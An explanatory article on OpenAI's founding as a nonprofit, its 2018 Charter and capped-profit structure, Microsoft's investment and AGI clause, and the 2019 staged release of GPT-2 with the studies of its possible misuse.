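# OpenAI's early reputation for safety, its decline, and what the case shows

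## What was OpenAI founded to be, and what is a reputation for safety?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. Technology investors and researchers founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Until late 2023, many people in and around the field expected it to handle the dangers of its technology with unusual care. That belief weakened after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. It weakened further as safety staff left and the company changed its legal structure to raise more money.

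OpenAI had no track record in 2015, so early trust in it rested on the founders' stated goals and the legal form they chose. Most later disputes about the company go back to one or the other.

### The launch

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in a blog post on December 11, 2015. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google, became research director. The co-chairs were Elon Musk and Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI (2015) described itself in the post as a non-profit research company that would develop "digital intelligence" for the good of all people, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

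OpenAI's founders reasoned that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task, though nobody could tell when. Such AI could do great good, or great damage if built or used wrongly. The founders thought it would be important to have a leading research institution by then that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They believed a nonprofit could do this because it had no shareholders to repay. OpenAI also promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish.

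The launch post describes OpenAI's motives, but not how it would test a system for danger or who could stop a release. The post also gave readers reason to expect more openness than at least two of the founders intended. Sutskever told Musk in an email that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open", and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in March of that year, after Musk had sued it.

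The word "safely" has since disappeared from the post. On launch day, Conn (2015) reproduced the post in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI to spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same wording a day later. By June 2026, the sentence on OpenAI's site ended "as possible". It is unclear when or why "safely" was removed, and a blog post is not binding, so the change is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct. However, the current page is an imperfect guide to what OpenAI told people in 2015.

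The post also said that nine backers, among them Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services, had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Press coverage was less careful to distinguish a commitment from a payment. Higginbotham (2015) reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that several technology giants had banded together to invest $1 billion.

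By OpenAI's account, the figure was Musk's idea. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. About eleven weeks after the launch, Altman emailed Musk to ask for $20 million a year for three years. Tech Emails, an online archive, collected the email from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

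OpenAI received far less than the $1 billion pledged. It reports under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, puts total donations at $130.5 million, about 13 percent of the pledge. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million, which would leave $92.5 million from other donors, consistent with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had never claimed to hold the full sum. But readers of the launch coverage would have thought it had enough money to do without investors, and by 2017 the founders had concluded that it did not.

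### The fear of Google

In private, the founders wrote a good deal about Google. Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked.

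Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. According to the critics' Not for Private Gain, DeepMind was then the leading AI company and the only major one explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI would later define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk thought DeepMind might succeed soon. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) released, he guessed that its chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Another email among the trial exhibits mentions a fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

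Altman's case depends heavily on its first premise, that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, the remaining question is who builds it, and founding another laboratory looks like a safety measure. Someone who thinks rivalry makes developers careless would instead see the new laboratory as a danger, because OpenAI's arrival gave Google a rival. The emails are consistent with both a sincere worry about concentrated power and an ordinary wish to win, and both motives were probably present.

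The founders at first disagreed on the legal form. In November 2015 Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk answered that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI cites this reply as evidence that Musk questioned the nonprofit from the start.

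### What a charity is

American law lets a nonprofit earn money and pay salaries, but a nonprofit has no owners. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the launch, and later attached it to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity regulator. Under the certificate, OpenAI has no stock and does not exist for the private gain of any person, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If it closes, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to government. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, recognized OpenAI as a charity in November 2016. In practice, directors who no longer want to run a charity may dissolve it but cannot take the assets back, as the California Department of Justice explains in its *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*.

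The directors of an ordinary company work for the benefit of its shareholders, while a charity's directors owe care and loyalty to the charity and its purpose. They may be personally liable if they fail in either duty. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), California and OpenAI restated that the nonprofit's board owes its duties to the organization, to the mission and to "the public beneficiaries".

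A charity has no shareholders to enforce this. OpenAI's bylaws made the directors its only voting members, so they elected and removed one another. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general acts on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does.

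An attorney general depends heavily on what charities report. California requires charities to register within thirty days of first receiving assets, which OpenAI said it did on January 7, 2016. The state's stamp on its registration form is dated August 28, 2017. For more than a year and a half, the regulator lacked the basic paperwork on a charity it was supposed to supervise, though the lapse was small and had nothing to do with safety.

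Donors have a weaker legal position than they may suppose. According to the California Department of Justice, a breach of charitable trust can be challenged in court by the attorney general, the charity itself, its directors, officers and members, and anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get them back). Musk had no contract. He testified in 2026 that he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. He sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Because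 the claims were dismissed as late, the ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its commitments to donors. OpenAI says that the nonprofit has always controlled the business, and that Musk wanted a for-profit in 2017 with himself in charge.

The wording of a charity's purpose matters because the law holds the charity to it, and OpenAI's was loose. Its 2015 certificate gives the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that will benefit the public, with open-source release "when applicable". The word "safe" does not appear in it. The wording about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity came later, although Delaware's 2025 announcement attaches it to the founding. Safety does appear in OpenAI's description of its activities on the California form, and in its 2016 tax return, where OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology".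 Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, notes that the wording in the tax return has some legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption.

OpenAI also told the IRS that it did not plan "any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. These statements described intentions, which can lawfully change. Charity law is good at stopping people from taking a charity's assets for themselves, but it is much less useful against honest misjudgment. A board that sincerely underestimated the danger of an AI system could approve its release without diverting any assets.

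### Safety reputation and reputation lag

A company's safety reputation is what outsiders believe about how carefully it handles the risks of its AI. That belief can be more or less favorable than the company's conduct warrants. Reputation lag is the time between a change in a company's conduct and the matching change in what a given audience believes about it. The lag can follow an improvement as well as a decline, so a company that becomes more careful may wait years for anyone to notice.

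The lag between a change at OpenAI and people noticing it is hard to measure, because both dates are hard to establish. In 2018, for example, OpenAI dropped from its tax return the statement that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The return was public, but Willison's year-by-year comparison of the wording did not appear until February 2026. That eight-year gap is at best an upper limit on the lag, because specialists may well have noticed sooner, and the practice may not have changed when the wording did.

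The definition refers to "a given audience" because there is no single public opinion of OpenAI. Five audiences matter to its story:

- AI researchers can read its papers, run whatever code it releases and compare notes with colleagues who work there.
- Employees see the work from inside, though most of them are outsiders to what the board and the executives decide. Their pay and careers also depend on the company.
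- The press works quickly and, at a launch, has little beyond the company's own statements. MIT Technology Review's 2015 headline contained both the billion dollars and the "kinder AI" before OpenAI had produced either.
- Officials can demand documents and hire experts, but they tend to start late. Delaware's attorney general opened her review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024, nearly nine years after the founding, and took a year over it.
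- The public knows the company mostly through its products and the news.

These groups therefore work from different evidence at any given time, some of it older than the rest. They also care about different things. A researcher may ask whether OpenAI studies how to control advanced systems, while a parent wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager, and both would call their answer a view about safety. In 2023, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, some employees worried about the push to commercialize products and thought the rollout was rushed. In May of that year, Altman assured Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission. A legislator who believed him and an employee who was worried could each have been reasoning well from the evidence they had. Some of the employees' concerns later reached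 officials directly when several former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, signed a letter urging California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's control, according to Fortune.

### OpenAI's legal forms

The original charity still exists, and each later form of OpenAI is a company under it. Most of the work moved to the first of these companies when it was created. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings that Fortune (2026) examined.

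The name of the latest form, "public benefit corporation", is confusing because it means a charity in California but a for-profit company in Delaware. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, explains in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* that the Delaware form essentially gives a company permission to consider aims other than profit. OpenAI describes it more strongly, as a requirement to advance the stated mission. The sequence below follows OpenAI's *Our structure*, with the 2019 details from its own timeline.

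- December 2015: nonprofit (OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity without owners).
- March 2019: capped profit (OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary of the charity, with a limit on investors' returns).
- October 2025: public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group PBC, a for-profit company whose board the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints).

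## What did the Charter, the nonprofit board and the profit cap promise?

OpenAI made its most detailed promises about safety and money in 2018 and 2019. In April 2018 it published the Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company. Both grew out of a 2017 argument among the founders about how to pay for computing.

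### The 2017 talks about a for-profit

In early 2016 Sutskever thought ideas mattered more than hardware, but by June 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote to Musk that researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, so the smallest cluster of machines that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems, to 5,000. He guessed that building AGI would ultimately require less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI released these emails in December 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit.

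The founders soon doubted that a nonprofit could raise such sums. According to a message Brockman sent on July 13, Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A month later, an OpenAI system beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

The talks failed over control. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to his liaison Shivon Zilis, to hold 50 to 60 percent of the equity. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told him that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that the prospect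 of a financial return had kept them from pressing the point sooner. Musk ended the discussions and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Brockman was less sure. In November 2017 he wrote in his journal that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation). Musk's lawyers cited the entry as evidence of deceit. OpenAI quoted the longer passage in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for staying involved, and declined because he might not be able to keep his word. The longer passage supports OpenAI on that point, but Brockman also worried in it that Musk could correctly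 say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. On either reading, two of the founders were unwilling to promise that OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit, and donors and the public did not know it.

OpenAI argues that computing costs left it no alternative because it needed billions of dollars a year, far more than it could raise in donations. There is good evidence for this. In 2017 Musk asked Microsoft to support the Dota project with 10,000 servers, and a Microsoft executive concluded that the cost made it "a non-starter", according to court documents reported by GeekWire, a technology news site. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In December 2018 Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

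The shortage was a forecast, however. In his November notes, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and he thought more money would not speed up the work at that point. The argument also holds only if OpenAI had to build AGI itself. A charity that wanted AGI to go well, whoever built it, could have worked on safety research and policy for far less money. OpenAI considered that option and rejected it in the Charter.

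### The Charter's principles

Brockman's email to Musk of January 31, 2018 contains an early version of two of the Charter's ideas. While discussing how to raise money, he wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he thought, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, since "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and should refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman may well have believed all of this, and he also understood that a reputation for good motives was useful to OpenAI.

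OpenAI arranged the Charter under four headings. The first, on broadly distributed benefits, commits the company to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI did not explain how much concentration would be undue, so a critic who accused it of breaking this promise would have trouble proving it.

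The same section contains the Charter's best-known sentence, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and the directors already owed one to the charity and its mission. The Charter did not give members of the public a right to sue. In the next sentence, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to "minimize" conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, which allows some conflicts to remain.

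Under "technical leadership", OpenAI explains why it builds AI instead of only studying its dangers. It writes that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This is plausible, since companies and governments may pay little attention to a laboratory that has fallen behind. But the principle also gives OpenAI a lasting reason to keep up with its rivals, and elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI warns against a race that leaves no time for safety. The Charter has no rule for choosing between keeping up and avoiding such a race.

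The last heading covers cooperation. OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would become more important. This gave readers in 2018 fair notice that the openness of the 2015 launch would not last. But OpenAI did not mention that it might also withhold research to protect a commercial lead, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which reason applied in a given case.

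### The pledge to stop competing

Under "long-term safety", the Charter contains OpenAI's most unusual promise, which was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". The idea is that a leading developer may cut corners because it fears the runner-up. If the runner-up promises to drop out and help, the leader can slow down with less fear of being overtaken.

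The Charter's pledge applies only if the leading developer is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI defined neither term. They presumably describe a developer that shares OpenAI's aim of benefiting everyone. Google DeepMind was the most obvious candidate to reach AGI first, but the founders had started OpenAI largely because they distrusted Google, so the pledge may never have covered DeepMind.

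The Charter also does not name anyone to judge whether a rival qualifies. By default, that decision fell to the nonprofit's board, which would rely heavily on advice from OpenAI's executives and researchers. These advisers would be assessing a competitor whose success could end their own project.

OpenAI said a typical condition for applying the pledge "might be" that a rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" at building AGI. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, which the rival would also have to accept. Estimating that chance depends on what counts as AGI and on the rival's unpublished work, so two honest forecasters could easily disagree about whether it was above 50 percent.

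The words "before we do" narrow the pledge further. If OpenAI thought a careful rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance was 65 percent, it would expect to finish first and could argue that the pledge did not apply. A close race between two strong developers is probably the most dangerous kind, and each could reasonably believe it was ahead. The pledge is clearest when OpenAI is well behind, which is also when it has the least to lose by giving up.

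Whether an outsider could have enforced the pledge is disputed. The critics' open letter Not for Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could hold OpenAI to the whole Charter because the for-profit's operating agreement put the Charter ahead of profit, the nonprofit managed the for-profit, and the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit. This chain is strong enough to stop a board that openly put investors first, but much weaker against a board that declared in good faith that no rival was sufficiently value-aligned, because an attorney general would then have to show that the directors' judgment breached their duty.

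No court has settled the matter, since Musk's 2026 case failed on timing alone. The pledge is still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, but it is missing from the newer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April of that year.

### Who controlled the 2019 company

OpenAI formed the for-profit partnership in Delaware on September 19, 2018, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). It announced the company almost six months later, on March 11, 2019. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he had learned of the capped-profit structure in 2018 over dinner with Altman, according to GeekWire.

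As OpenAI later described it, control ran downward through three organizations:

1. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top, under its board of directors.
2. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC.
3. The management company ran OpenAI LP, the for-profit that employed most of the staff.

Investors and employees with a financial stake were limited partners in OpenAI LP. They shared in its returns but did not choose its directors.

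In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) set out two rules to keep financial interests from swaying the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes. Three members (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company.

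These rules were stricter than a general promise to avoid conflicts, but they covered only stakes in the partnership. Reid Hoffman, one of the five outside directors, had ties to investors that the rules did not clearly cover. His charitable foundation was among the first investors, but its investment was not obviously a personal stake. He also sits on the board of Microsoft, which invested later in 2019, but a seat on an investor's board is not a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI also did not explain who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict. The rules could have worked well with scrupulous directors, and there is no evidence that Hoffman voted improperly.

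OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees opened with a large purple box stating that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Under the operating agreement, the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The agreement also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman later told Musk by text message that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

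Legally, these terms mainly protected the board from its investors. Shareholders might sue an ordinary company for giving up a profitable product it considered too dangerous, but OpenAI's investors had agreed in advance that OpenAI might do this. The terms made caution easier but did not require it. The board could still release such a product if it believed the release served the mission.

According to Not for Private Gain, someone asked Brockman in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. He answered that OpenAI needed to write its own rules, such as a duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

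### How the profit cap worked

The cap limited each investor's total return to a multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors. TechCrunch, a technology news site, gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied.

The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to OpenAI's first round, which raised a little over $100 million according to ProMarket. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Microsoft's seems to have been much lower. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times, as GeekWire reported from the trial. The $92 billion was probably the most that Microsoft's caps allowed, since,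 according to a footnote, the amount would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

The table shows how much would be left for the nonprofit under each multiple if a single investor put in $1 billion. It excludes the claims of employees and other investors.

| Profits available to pay out | Investor receives (cap of 100 times) | Nonprofit receives (cap of 100 times) | Nonprofit receives (cap of 7 times) |
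|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | nothing | $43 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | nothing | $93 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | $993 billion |

A cap of 100 times the original investment has no effect on a merely successful company, because very few investments return that much. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared the cap to the returns from investing early in a company that does extremely well. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

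OpenAI could reasonably answer that it designed the cap for the case where it succeeded in building AGI, which it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. In the bottom row of the table, even the loose cap sends 90 percent of the profits to the nonprofit. The first investors had also taken a large risk on a laboratory with no product.

The cap was weaker as a safety measure. Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had worried about "the incentive for unlimited profit", but the cap changes an investor's incentive only when returns get close to it. Until then, the investor gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does, and has the same reason to want a product released quickly. OpenAI would reach the cap, if at all, only after years of commercial pressure.

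The annual increase in Microsoft's cap weakened the limit further. At 20 percent a year, a cap doubles in about four years and grows roughly sixfold in ten. If profits grow more slowly than that, they may never reach the cap.

Yet OpenAI grew so fast that even the original cap might have come to matter. Ignoring dilution from later fundraising, a stake bought when the company was worth $3 billion would have gained a hundredfold on paper by May 2025, when its valuation had reached $300 billion. That October, OpenAI replaced capped returns with ordinary stock.

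### Microsoft's investment and the AGI exclusion

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and could add another $1 billion later, as GeekWire reported. In return, OpenAI would buy cloud computing only from Microsoft and let Microsoft use its technology commercially. Scott and Hood had asked Microsoft's board to approve the deal largely because Google had pulled ahead in AI. Hood expected Microsoft to make far more from selling cloud computing than from any capped return, so the cap covered only part of what Microsoft stood to gain.

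Microsoft received no seat on OpenAI's board, but it got approval rights over "Major Decisions", which an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 defined to include changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution, according to GeekWire. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of these decisions alone. Microsoft's Michael Wetter testified in 2026 that the company had never refused a request.

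This right was hard to reconcile with the pledge to stop competing. In March 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. Four months later, a merger needed the consent of Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion and was trying to catch up with Google. OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging, and its lawyers could have argued that the duty to the Charter overrode Microsoft's objection. But it was no longer clear that the board could carry out the promise on its own.

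OpenAI also planned to exclude AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights and have the nonprofit govern it. When it announced the deal, OpenAI said it would license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". If the exclusion worked, OpenAI's largest investor would have no commercial rights to the most powerful and dangerous system OpenAI ever built.

Somebody would have to decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and the Charter's definition, systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", is hard to apply in a contract worth billions. Willison (2026) traces the clause's later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to a 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement between the companies tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under this financial test, a system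 could be dangerous long before the exclusion took effect. The companies handed the decision about AGI to an independent panel in October 2025 and dropped the exclusion in April 2026.

### Which promises were binding

The promises differ mainly in who could enforce them. Some were in contracts or followed from charity law. Others took effect only if the board decided they applied, and several were statements of intent. The classification below covers OpenAI's 2019 structure.

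| Promise | Status | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the company | Legally binding | The nonprofit, under the attorneys general's supervision |
| The mission comes before profit | Legally binding on those who signed | The nonprofit; the attorneys general indirectly |
| Investors' returns have a limit | Legally binding | The nonprofit |
| Microsoft gets no rights to AGI | Legally binding | OpenAI |
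| Stop competing with a safer project | Board's decision | Probably nobody, unless the board acted in bad faith |
| Limits on directors' stakes and votes | Probably the board's decision, since the directors were the nonprofit's only voting members | The directors; the attorneys general in a serious breach |
| Lower caps in later rounds | Board's decision | Nobody |
| Avoid unduly concentrating power | Declaratory | Nobody |
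| Stay at the cutting edge; share safety research | Declaratory | Nobody |
| Develop technology, not commercial products | Declaratory | Nobody |

The Charter's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity is hard to place in the table. The wording was declaratory, but charity law imposed a similar duty on the directors regardless of the Charter.

Even the binding promises could be weakened, because the parties to a contract can agree to change it. Investors had good reason to want a higher profit cap, and Microsoft had good reason to want rights to AGI. Only the nonprofit had a reason to refuse, but its board also wanted the investors' money to pay for computing. The public was not a party to these contracts, so it depended on the directors to refuse such changes and on two attorneys general to notice if the directors agreed to them.

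## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2, and was the caution justified?

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. It acted on that expectation ten months later, on February 14, 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. AI researchers at the time usually shared their models. The announcement made OpenAI much better known, and researchers argued for months about whether the company was being careful or advertising itself.

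### What GPT-2 could do

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. It can continue any passage by adding one predicted word after another. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and more than ten times the data. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages.

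GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose from a short prompt. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it often did badly on technical ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make it much cheaper, so that a propagandist who had been paying writers could fill a website with articles for almost nothing.

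OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the learned parameter values needed to run it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model without its help. It hoped to limit initial access to the technology and give the field time to discuss what to do.

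### "Too dangerous to release"

Many people remember the episode by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which does not appear in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. On February 14, many stories appeared about an AI too dangerous for the public. OpenAI's representatives later said that they had not known the model to be dangerous but had not been sure it was safe. They also said that they were more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

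The difference matters because calling a model too dangerous implies knowing something about it, and OpenAI said it did not know enough. Still, OpenAI had praised the model's abilities and explained its fear of malicious uses in the same few lines, so a journalist could reasonably conclude that it thought this particular model was a threat. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for mixing news about one system with a general argument about publication, and the press for its headlines.

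Researchers were angry that OpenAI had briefed journalists first. Matt Gardner, who worked on language models, wrote that he knew of no researcher who had seen the large model, although journalists had. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally blew it up". An embargo is routine and does not show an intent to exaggerate, but it meant that reporters had to describe the model before independent experts could test it. They relied heavily on sample texts that OpenAI had picked by hand. OpenAI acknowledged the selection in a footnote, though it thought the samples were fairly representative.

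### The staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months, not to release the full model. In May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions of the model, with time in between to study misuse. The table gives the sizes OpenAI settled on. Older accounts differ slightly because OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

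| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Work before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI discussed publication rules with other members of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits |
| May | 355 million | Cornell researchers tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles; OpenAI published sample texts from all four sizes so that others could study detection |
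| August | 774 million | Four outside institutions studied credibility, extremist use, bias and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | None; OpenAI published the full weights |

Staged release has a weakness when a company publishes the weights. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse of the 355-million-parameter version, it could have withheld the next one, but not recalled copies people had already downloaded. Testing a small model also doesn't fully show what a larger one can do. OpenAI partly addressed this second problem by giving the larger versions to outside partners before releasing them to the public. By August it had written a standard legal agreement for such sharing that other developers could reuse.

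### What the studies found

OpenAI gathered the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019). The best-known came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who asked people to judge articles written with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group found the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 texts from a larger set, as a propagandist might, so the survey measured what a person could do with the model, and GPT-2 alone would probably have done worse.

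By November Cornell had compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This is sensible for a single release, because a model adds little danger if the public already has one almost as good. But a developer could use the same argument to justify a long series of small steps without ever asking whether the total increase was acceptable. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million version to the full one, more than four times the final increase.

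The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism studied a more specific danger, that extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Its researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a specialized set of texts) to imitate four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models produced synthetic propaganda for each. The researchers showed that an extremist group with the skill and interest could do this, but they did not find a group that had done so.

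OpenAI also trained a detector to tell the full model's output from ordinary web text. It recognized GPT-2's writing about 95 percent of the time. Most text on a typical website comes from people, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, and the detector was right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of post. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be false alarms. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, which would cut the false alarms in this example to about ten.

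The widespread misuse OpenAI feared did not occur. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. OpenAI admitted it could not know about every threat. A government that used GPT-2 for propaganda would have had good reason to hide it, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had yet had access to the full version. Stronger evidence came only after November, when anyone could download the full model and the harm OpenAI had feared still did not follow.

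### Two students rebuild it

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected the work to take another organization at least a couple of months.

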